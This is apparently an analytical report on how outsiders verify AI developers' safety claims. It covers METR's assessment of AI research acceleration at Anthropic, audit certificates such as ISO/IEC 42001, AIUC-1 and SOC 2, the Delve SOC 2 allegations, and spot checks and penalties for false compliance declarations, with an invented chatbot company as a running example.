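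Reviewing the reasoning in a safety report can be useful even with limited access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. Finding these faults mainly required knowledge of the subject and a willingness to criticise the argument.

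### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

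*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR saw benchmark scores that Anthropic had produced for those models.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

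The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a lower impression of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

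METR therefore found that the public report understated the acceleration. The published sentence might still have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have caught this problem. Finding it required someone who could compare the public wording with the private estimate and the doubts about it.

The finding mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold near that number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore reject part of a company's argument and still accept its main conclusion.

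### What readers can still check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

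Readers can still examine the published numbers. The main estimate, based on a combined score from many benchmarks, is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see, so readers can't judge whether METR was right to settle on a figure near two.

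The scores of released models are easier to check, but they don't settle whether the pace of AI progress has lastingly changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the arrival of Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The scores of internal models make that explanation much less convincing, but nobody outside can reproduce them.

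Readers can apply Anthropic's published threshold for themselves, as Cotra (2026) did in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using the public assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

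Redactions need not remove this much. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can at least tell the public whether the redactions change the argument.

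### Four levels of assurance

The label "independently assessed" could describe either METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 or its eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such assessments. Brundage and some co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and several others work at organisations that carry out assessments, including METR.

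| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks' access to the system, with documents and statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the documents | Hidden abilities, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of access to internal evidence and the company's safety arguments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
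| AAL-3, high | Full information on all company activities, with monitoring over several years | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in the cryptography |

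An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. For Tarn, an AAL-1 audit would cover the refusal rate, and an AAL-2 audit could also cover the claim about testing before release.

At AAL-3, auditors would detect secret training runs by tracking how a company uses its computing power, a method called compute accounting. If Tarn's chips were busy for four weeks and its listed projects accounted for only three, the auditors would ask what the chips were used for in the remaining week.

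Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with enough early investment.

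METR's work on research acceleration lasted for months and drew on direct internal evidence, as AAL-2 requires. But it covered a single question, and METR did not run the unreleased models to confirm their scores, so the work doesn't fit neatly into one level. A label such as "AAL-2" would be useful to buyers only if it came with the scope of the audit and a list of the requests the company refused.

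### Security and trade secrets

Developers have reasonable objections to opening their records. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. After METR published its assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone worried about the pace of AI development has reason to take that argument seriously, though it also suits Anthropic's interest in keeping information from competitors.

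Attackers can target evaluators too. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

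Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. An AI developer could require auditors to work on its premises or on monitored devices, limit each auditor to part of the evidence, and make them liable for leaks. Technical methods might let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such method, though only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

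Anthropic has adopted some of these measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can require some redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

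These arrangements deal fairly well with the risk of leaks, but they leave the public dependent on the evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditing works best with settled methods and claims that can be clearly proved or disproved, and that research on losing control of AI has neither yet. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop those methods. This objection applies much more to a judgement about catastrophic risk than to a refusal rate, because an outsider who measures a refusal rate can publish the method and keep the dangerous prompts private.

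Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Either would let people who don't work for Anthropic or METR see the evidence, though they would need enough expertise to notice if METR had misread it.

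## Third-party audits and certificates

Few customers could send staff into a developer's offices for eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic. Most rely on a certificate or report from an outside firm that the developer has hired. Suppose the insurer will renew its contract with Tarn, the invented chatbot company, only if Tarn gets one. Tarn could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a newer certificate called AIUC-1, or a SOC 2 report. Each covers something different, and none covers everything Tarn declared.

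### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an annex adds 38 controls under nine themes, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026).

Tarn first chooses the scope, which might be the whole company or only the team that runs the chatbot. If it left out the engineers who tuned the new model in September, the auditors would have little reason to talk to them. Tarn then lists which of the 38 controls it applies and gives a reason for each one it omits.

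The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads Tarn's policies, risk assessments and internal audit results to decide whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the policies. If Tarn changed its chatbot 40 times in a year, the auditor might pick six changes and ask for the risk assessment for each.

If Tarn had skipped the assessment for one of the 40 changes, a random sample of six would miss it 85 per cent of the time. If Tarn had skipped ten, the sample would include at least one of them about 85 per cent of the time. Sampling is much better at finding repeated lapses than a single one, and Tarn's model swap in September was a single lapse. A good auditor would improve the odds by choosing the largest changes.

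The auditor records any failures as nonconformities. Tarn must correct a major one before it can get the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one is usually enough. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify Tarn. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. StartISO's *Module 5* gives an example timetable in which a company certified in May 2025 has surveillance audits in March 2026 and March 2027 and a full audit in April 2028. The certification body can suspend the certificate if it finds a major failure or the company stops cooperating.

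None of this requires the auditor to test the chatbot. UL Solutions, a large certifier, states in its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) that certification is no "guarantee of safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". A chatbot could answer dangerous requests even if Tarn had assessed that risk, assigned someone to manage it and kept good records. The certificate supports Tarn's claim that it tests models before release, since an auditor may have looked at some of the test records, but it is poor evidence for a refusal rate of 98 per cent.

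### Testing the agent as well

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 applies to particular agents and includes tests of how they behave.

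AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC approved to audit against the standard. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent with hostile inputs for invented answers, leaked data and unsafe tool use. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, another auditor, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts.

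This is much closer to what the insurer wants to know, but the scope matters. The standard does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A vendor can also meet some of the more judgement-based controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, a voice agent that interviews the firm's own professionals to collect their expertise. A client who saw only "AIUC-1 certified" might assume that the certificate covered the rest of KPMG's AI. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certification was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

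### An opinion on security controls

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a supplier's controls over customer data are well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period. It always covers security and can also cover availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue one, under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

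Suppliers often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". Both terms are wrong, because the auditor gives an opinion and can list exceptions where a control failed. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". The full report is more useful than any badge because it describes each test and its result. Suppliers may share it only with readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so the insurer should ask Tarn for a copy.

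The SOC 2 report could help the insurer check Tarn's promise about customer data. For example, the auditor might have tested who could open stored support conversations and found that Tarn never removed former staff's access. But SOC 2 was not designed to cover an agent's behaviour. The AICPA is taking comments on proposed changes to its criteria until mid-January, and KPMG expects the new criteria to cover AI. The AICPA and AIUC are also piloting a joint product that combines their two schemes, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

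### When the model changes between audits

Tarn replaced its model six months after it filed its registry entry. The same swap would have a different effect under each scheme.

| Scheme | What the outsider examines | Timetable | After a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Three-year certificate, yearly surveillance | Tarn must reassess significant risks itself; an auditor may sample the change at the next visit |
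| AIUC-1 | A particular agent, with technical tests | Yearly audit, tests every quarter | The next quarterly tests should cover the new model, if it is still in scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over customer data | Opinion on a date or a past period, usually renewed each year | The existing report does not change |

Quarterly testing is the best of these arrangements for a product that changes often, though a new model could still go untested for up to three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also ask which model version AIUC tested.

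A supplier often covers the time since its last SOC 2 report with a "bridge letter", in which its own managers state that nothing important has changed. The auditor does not check the letter, so if the insurer accepted one from Tarn in October, it would again be relying on self-attestation.

Certifiers can also skip their own scheduled reviews. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this recheck more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, leaving sites with current seals based on old reviews. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

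### What a badge tells a buyer

The value of a badge depends on what share of applicants comply with the standard and how often the audit passes those that don't. Suppose 100 companies apply and 60 comply. If the audit passes 95 per cent of the compliant companies and 30 per cent of the others, 57 compliant and 12 non-compliant companies get the badge.

share of badge holders that comply = 57 ÷ (57 + 12) ≈ 83%

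A buyer who picks a badge holder at random therefore has an 83 per cent chance of getting a compliant supplier, up from 60 per cent before the audit. If the auditor passed everyone, the figure would stay at 60 per cent. The same would happen if the auditor failed half of the compliant suppliers and half of the non-compliant ones, so a high failure rate alone does not show that an audit is any good.

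If only 30 of the 100 applicants complied, 58 per cent of the badge holders would be compliant after the same audit. That is slightly lower than the share if every applicant in the first example had received a badge without being checked. Compliance can also lapse after the audit. If a tenth of the compliant badge holders in the first example stopped complying before their next audit, the share would fall from 83 per cent to about 74.

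Certifiers rarely publish the information needed for this calculation. Someone has to find out how the scheme treats applicants that should fail, for example by submitting test applications that should fail, because neither the number of certificates nor the overall pass rate shows this.

### Energy Star and the petrol alarm clock

The US Government Accountability Office tested Energy Star, a voluntary label for energy-efficient products, by submitting 20 fake products from four invented companies. Manufacturers at the time could largely qualify on their own test results. The office reported in March 2010 that 15 of the products had been approved, including a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a portable generator. Real companies contacted two of the fake ones to buy products because they had found those two on the official list of Energy Star partners.

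The 20 fakes were not a random sample of bad products, but a scheme that passed 75 per cent of non-compliant applicants would help buyers little. In the earlier example, 66 per cent of badge holders would comply instead of 83 per cent.

Most real Energy Star products still seem to have met the programme's standard. When the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a sample of labelled products tested in 2009, almost all of them passed. Well-known manufacturers had reputations to protect and expected competitors to test their products, so most applicants may have been honest even though the programme could not stop a dishonest one.

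From 2011 the EPA required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and to have an outside certifier review the results before using the label. Each year, certifiers also had to retest some products already on sale. The EPA has since reported that more than 90 per cent of the retested products passed.

That is a good result, but it doesn't show that outside certification raised compliance, because compliance was already high in the 2009 sample and the later tests covered different products. The reform's clearest benefit is that a company can no longer get the label by typing invented figures into a form. An AI registry that relies on questionnaires has the same weakness the investigators exploited, and its operator could test for it in a similar way, by submitting a fictitious chatbot.

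### Who applies and who pays

Outside certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that held a TRUSTe seal with other websites, using safety ratings from a company that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

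TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal was easy to get, and the seal was most valuable to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust. Edelman found that sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The safety ratings he used measured different things from TRUSTe's privacy rules, so a site rated untrustworthy had not necessarily broken those rules. The seal was still a bad guide for visitors who took it as a general sign that a site was safe.

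A more careful auditor may also be reluctant to fail a client who can hire somebody else next year. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants.

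Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent teams sent by the researchers measured again and found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed the audit. If the other 7 were all real violators, 41 of the 93 complied, so a pass raised the chance that a plant was compliant from 41 to about 44 per cent.

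For roughly half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also remeasured a random sample of the readings and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

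The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI management system. But the auditors were local professionals doing the same job under both arrangements, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a lack of skill.

ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2 all let the company choose its auditor. AIUC has further interests because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that companies can buy once certified. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would lose them money on the agents they insure.

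This is a reasonable argument if AIUC bears a large share of those losses. Even then, AIUC would earn money from a new policy straight away, while the losses from a careless certificate might take years to appear.

### The Delve affair

Concerns about SOC 2 became acute in 2026. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies gather evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It promised to cut the work from months to days, and a founder told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers (*The Delve Scandal*).

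In December 2025, someone emailed a few hundred of those customers to say that a Google spreadsheet, open to anyone with the link, had exposed their draft audit reports. An anonymous author who worked for one of the customers compared notes with people at others and published the results in March 2026 in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the main allegation is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the customer's name and logo changed.

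DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before customers had supplied evidence, and that audit firms approved them without proper checks. Customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. DeepDelver's employer received a public "trust page" that listed many security measures before the company had done any work. The page included a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, although the company had only run an automated scan.

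Delve's low price should have been a warning. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 when the employer threatened to go elsewhere. By then the offer included an ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Spending the full $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid $30 an hour and left nothing for an auditor.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies faking reports or evidence. It says that customers can choose their own auditor, that licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final reports, and that the minutes were templates for customers to edit. It also says similar reports are to be expected when many companies adopt the same standard controls.

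Part of this defence is sound, since two companies that require strong passwords may well describe the rule in the same words. But shared controls do not explain why the reports contain the same grammatical errors, or why auditors would sign nearly identical reports on hundreds of businesses. Delve accepts that its software provides a draft report. The main question is therefore what the auditors did between receiving the draft and signing it, and their working papers would be the best evidence.

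Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme in early April, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). By then Delve also faced a separate accusation of selling another company's open-source software as its own, so the removal is weak evidence about the audits. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. Neither an investor's decision nor a lawsuit is an official finding, and the allegations about the audits remain disputed.

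A leak exposed the reports. Each customer saw only its own report, and a buyer usually saw one supplier's at a time, so a copied report could look normal. Accountants had already described the problem in general terms. In February, before DeepDelver published, a director at Schellman told *Journal of Accountancy* that some firms' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

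The AICPA has since told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs should typically compare about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. This check is sensible and takes little effort. It would have a good chance of exposing an audit firm that issued hundreds of copies, but it would not detect one that varied its wording and still tested nothing.

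In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), IANS Research warns that companies that trusted the reports may carry the liability if a certification is flawed. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking who signed the report, how many such reports the firm issues each year and how long the work took.

### Accreditation and licences

The usual remedy for unreliable certifiers is accreditation, in which another body checks their competence and independence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify organizations to ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting firms have begun to qualify. In July, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the accreditation of one such firm, the American firm Aprio.

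One of the more useful rules, found in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, bars a certifier from giving a client company-specific advice as a consultant. If the certifier had designed Tarn's risk process, it would later be auditing its own work. AIUC allows more overlap, since it helps a company close its gaps and then tests the result. A separate firm carries out the final audit, but AIUC also accredits that firm.

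Accreditors read certifiers' procedures, inspect some of their files and watch some audits. They do not repeat each client's audit, so, like the certifiers, they rely on a sample and could easily miss one bad certificate. They also charge the certifiers they accredit. Above all, accreditation still lets the client choose and pay its certifier, which is one of the things the Gujarat trial changed. A registry could copy the trial by collecting a fixed fee from every applicant, assigning an accredited auditor at random and paying a second auditor to repeat a few audits, although some companies would refuse to join on those terms.

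The United States is debating whether evaluators of advanced AI should need a government licence. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

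Licensing would let the government exclude evaluators who are incompetent or too close to a developer, and the rest would have a licence they could lose. But few people can do this work, and a regulator would have to write an entry test for a field whose methods are not yet settled. A badly designed test could favour large accounting firms over the small research groups that have found some of the most serious problems.

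Experience with SOC 2 suggests that licensing auditors may not be enough to ensure reliable reports. Accountants already need a licence to sign SOC 2 reports, and their state boards can revoke it. Delve says in its defence that licensed auditors issued every report. If DeepDelver is right, those auditors still signed hundreds of nearly identical reports, and a licensing board would have had no reason to investigate until somebody compared them.

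## Spot checks and penalties for false declarations

Few registries can afford to audit every entry. A cheaper approach is to check some entries and penalize companies for false ones. Whether this works depends on how many entries the registry checks, how good the checks are, and how much a company loses if it gets caught.

### When a false answer pays

Suppose Tarn, the invented chatbot company, can save $200,000 by declaring that it keeps customers' data out of training without building the separate storage this requires. Call this gain G. Let p be the chance that somebody checks the entry, q the chance that the check finds the falsehood, and L everything Tarn loses if it does. On average, the false answer pays if

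G > p × q × L

If L is $2 million and q is 0.8, the answer stops paying when p reaches

G ÷ (q × L) = 200,000 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000,000) = 12.5%

The registry therefore has to check one entry in eight. If the penalty were half as large, or a check half as likely to catch a falsehood, it would have to check one in four. If Tarn stood to lose only $200,000, checking every entry would not be enough, because the checks would still miss one falsehood in five.

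Detecting that a registry contains false entries takes far fewer checks. If 10 per cent of entries are false and a check always spots a false one, the chance that n random checks find none is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 29 checks. If a check spots a false entry only 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8), the number rises to 36. If checks always work but only 1 per cent of entries are false, it rises to 299. The size of the registry hardly affects these numbers unless the registry is small.

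In a registry of 1,000 entries, though, 29 checks would find about three of the 100 false ones. They would also cover only 2.9 per cent of declarants, and deterring Tarn would take 125 checks, or 12.5 per cent.

The model assumes that companies weigh the expected penalty against the benefit of a false declaration, but many developers with wrong app-store privacy labels had misunderstood the form. A clearer question would have helped them more than a larger fine. Heavy penalties for honest mistakes could also drive careful companies out of a voluntary registry. The effect of a penalty also varies by company, because a well-known company may lose more from the bad publicity than from the fine, while a start-up with no assets may never pay the fine. A manager who expects to change jobs before any penalty arrives may not count L in full.

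### Two contractors and their scores

US defence contracting provides the best evidence on false self-declarations when money is at stake. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, score themselves and file the result in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

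| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Score it reported | 104, in January 2021 | 110, in October 2021 |
| Later assessment | −142, in July 2022 | −170, in February 2024 |
| Assessor | A consultant | The government |
| Settlement | $4.6 million, in March 2025 | $507,144, in June 2026 |

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In July 2022 a consultant's review found that it had put only about 22 per cent of the controls in place, according to Ridgway, Simon and colleagues in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*. The score of 104 it had reported in January 2021 might conceivably have been an honest mistake, but the company left it in place for eleven months after being told the real figure. It filed a new score, which JD Supra gives as 57, three months after the government had served it with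 a subpoena.

The company's head of security started the case by suing under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of what the government recovers. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* reports that the whistleblower's share was $851,000, or about 18 per cent. A reward of that size raises p even without spot checks, because it gives people who can see the records a reason to report false claims.

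The case of LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two Navy contracts, is less clear-cut because the two scores are 28 months apart and the company's systems could have changed in between. The government alleges that important controls were missing from May 2021, before the company claimed a perfect score. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that these remain allegations and that nobody has determined liability.

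The $507,144 settlement was mild. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that half of it was restitution, and that LOGZONE received $682,193 under the contracts in the period concerned. If the restitution roughly equals what the company gained, L was twice G, and a false score would be profitable unless p × q exceeded one half. A court can order triple damages, which lowers the threshold to one third, and can add a penalty for each false claim. Legal fees and lost contracts lower the threshold further. Even so, the government would have to catch a large share of false scores for the fines alone to deter them.

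The Department of Defense checks very few companies. In its rule on contractor assessments, the department reported that its assessors had examined 357 organisations (Department of Defense, 2024). By its later count, more than 100,000 companies need an outside assessment, so the assessors had reached fewer than 0.4 per cent of them. The assessors also choose companies partly by the importance of their work, so a small supplier is presumably even less likely to be visited.

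### How wrong the average score is

MORSECORP overstated its score by 246 points and LOGZONE apparently by 280, but these figures can't be typical. Prosecutors have little reason to sue a contractor that claimed 95 and deserved 88, and employees are more likely to report a gross falsehood than a small one. Settlements also leave out contractors whose scores were right.

Government assessments cover a wider group. According to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*, John Ellis, an official at the Defense Contract Management Agency, said that only 25 per cent of the companies the agency had assessed over the previous few years complied with the NIST requirements. Federal News Network reports that about 300 contractors had been reviewed since 2019.

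A company that misses one of the 110 requirements doesn't comply, but it may have truthfully reported a score below 110 with a plan to fix the gap, so the 75 per cent had not necessarily lied. The assessors also had not picked the companies at random. Measuring the average error in reported scores would require comparing them with assessed scores for a random sample, and the department does not seem to have published such a comparison.

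The Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General examined 29 contractors in five audits between 2018 and 2023. In four of the audits, some contractors did not enforce strong passwords or a second login step, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). The Inspector General also found that, of ten research contractors in one audit, five did not properly protect sensitive data on removable media and four left unused accounts open. These failures are more worrying than a missing document because the measures are basic. In all five audits, contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance.

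Contractors have become less sure of their scores. In a survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to 51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The share who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 per cent in a year (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Still, an average of 51 suggests that many contractors are willing to report a poor score.

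A second vendor's survey, of 273 contractors, found much more confidence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that 96 per cent believed their score would withstand review, but only 60 per cent had a current score on file. More than a third were therefore confident without having a current score on file.

### The plan for outside assessment

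In 2019 the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from self-attestation. For most contractors, it added only new ways of proving that they met existing security requirements. Companies with less sensitive information would still assess themselves against 15 requirements. Most of those with controlled defence information would need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors would examine companies on the most critical programmes. Self-assessments under the scheme began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to become a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026.

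Assessment firms must themselves meet 12 requirements before the Cyber AB, a non-profit, authorises them on the department's behalf. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of these firms. Officials had ensured that all 11 met ten of the requirements. But the Cyber AB had authorised four without verifying that their quality control leads held the right certificate, and all 11 without adequately verifying that they had the necessary certified people on staff or under contract. The inspector general blamed the department for having no process to check the Cyber AB's work.

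The audit found that nobody had verified the firms' competence, the same weakness the scheme was meant to correct among contractors. It did not find that the firms were incompetent, and some may have had every certificate they needed.

### Why the Pentagon stopped

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the department suspended the outside assessments. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that the coming phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, and that more than 100,000 companies needed assessments from about 100 approved assessors. "The math just simply doesn't math," Davies told reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Officials feared that small suppliers would leave defence work.

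The capacity problem was real, but less severe than "100 assessors" suggests. The Cyber AB (2026) counts over 110 assessment firms, which can draw on more than 1,100 certified assessors. The rules require three assessors for each job, so they could form about 370 teams. To assess 100,000 companies every three years, each team would have to finish about 90 a year, or nearly two a week. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors.

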